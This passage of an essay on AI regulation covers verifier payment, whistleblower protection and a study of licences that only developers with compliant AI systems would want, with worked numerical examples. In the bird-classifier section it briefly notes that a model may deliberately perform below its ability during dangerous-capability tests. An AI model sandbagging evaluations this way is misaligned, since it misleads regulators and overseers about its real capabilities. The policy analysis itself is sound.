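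The model also leaves out false alarms. A real verifier that lost money for missing a danger, but not for reporting one that didn't exist, would have the same reason to over-report as a bank does. SB 813 avoids this by not tying payment to the result. But in the model, a flat payment gives regulators no reason to improve. California would have to rely on the agency's power to suspend bad verifiers, which also requires the agency to identify them.

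### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell the government about dangers that both the developer and its verifier have missed or hidden. Their evidence is especially useful for punishing concealment, because they may know what executives had read before signing the report.

Suppose ten employees know about a dangerous test result, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 40%. If better protection raised each employee's chance to 10%, the overall chance would rise to 65%. But if the developer responded by telling only three people, the overall chance would fall to 27%, lower than before the protection.

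Whistleblower protection therefore works better alongside a rule that certain people, such as the outside evaluator in Anthropic's proposal, must see all test results. The protection also has to cover contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out, because a developer could otherwise give them the most sensitive tests.

### Licences that only safe developers want

A regulator could also try to make entering the market unprofitable for unsafe developers, so that it wouldn't need to catch them. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies when this is possible. In its model, a developer knows how its AI system behaves, while the regulator sees only a limited sample of the system's outputs. The developer pays an entry fee and chooses a licence, which caps the developer's earnings based on how the system performs in the sample.

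Suppose the fee is $10 million, and the licence lets a developer earn $40 million if its system passes a test and nothing if it fails. A safe system passes 90% of the time, so its developer expects to earn $36 million and enters the market. An unsafe one passes 20% of the time, so its developer expects to earn $8 million and stays out, even if the regulator doesn't know in advance which system is safe.

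Singh and colleagues proved that a regulator can keep out every non-compliant developer and keep every compliant one only if the set of non-compliant systems is closed and convex. The set is closed if it includes its boundary, and convex if randomly mixing two non-compliant systems always produces another non-compliant one.

Many sensible rules fail this condition. Suppose a rule requires that a system help with less than 6% of dangerous biology requests and less than 6% of dangerous hacking requests. Model A helps with 10% of the biology requests and none of the hacking requests, while model B helps with none of the biology requests and 10% of the hacking requests. Both break the rule. But if the developer sends each request to A or B with equal probability, the combined service helps with 5% of each kind and passes.

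No licence can solve this problem. The combined service's expected earnings are the average of A's and B's expected earnings. If that average is above the entry fee, at least one of the two is also above it. So the regulator must either admit a system that breaks the rule or exclude one that follows it.

The regulator could instead limit the sum of the two rates. Mixing A and B wouldn't help then, because the sum would stay at 10%. But a limit of 8% would exclude a model that helps with 5% of each kind of request, while a limit of 11% would admit both A and B. Singh and colleagues also suggest rejecting every possible mixture of non-compliant systems, which keeps out the unsafe developers but also excludes some safe ones.

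They tested the idea with software that identifies birds in photographs. The rule was meant to exclude models that relied on the background, for example by assuming that any bird over water was a waterbird. With an entry fee of 15 and a maximum licence value of 250, a model trained to avoid this shortcut reached the maximum, while an ordinary model couldn't recover its fee. The experiment shows that such a licence can work when the regulator has many photographs with known answers. Dangerous capabilities are harder to regulate this way, partly because a model may perform below its ability during a test.

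The result also assumes that developers know whether their own systems comply. In the example with the $10 million fee, a developer that hasn't tested its system but thinks it is 90% likely to be safe expects to earn $33.2 million, so it enters anyway. Testing first would save it only $200,000 on average, less than the $1 million cost of a test.
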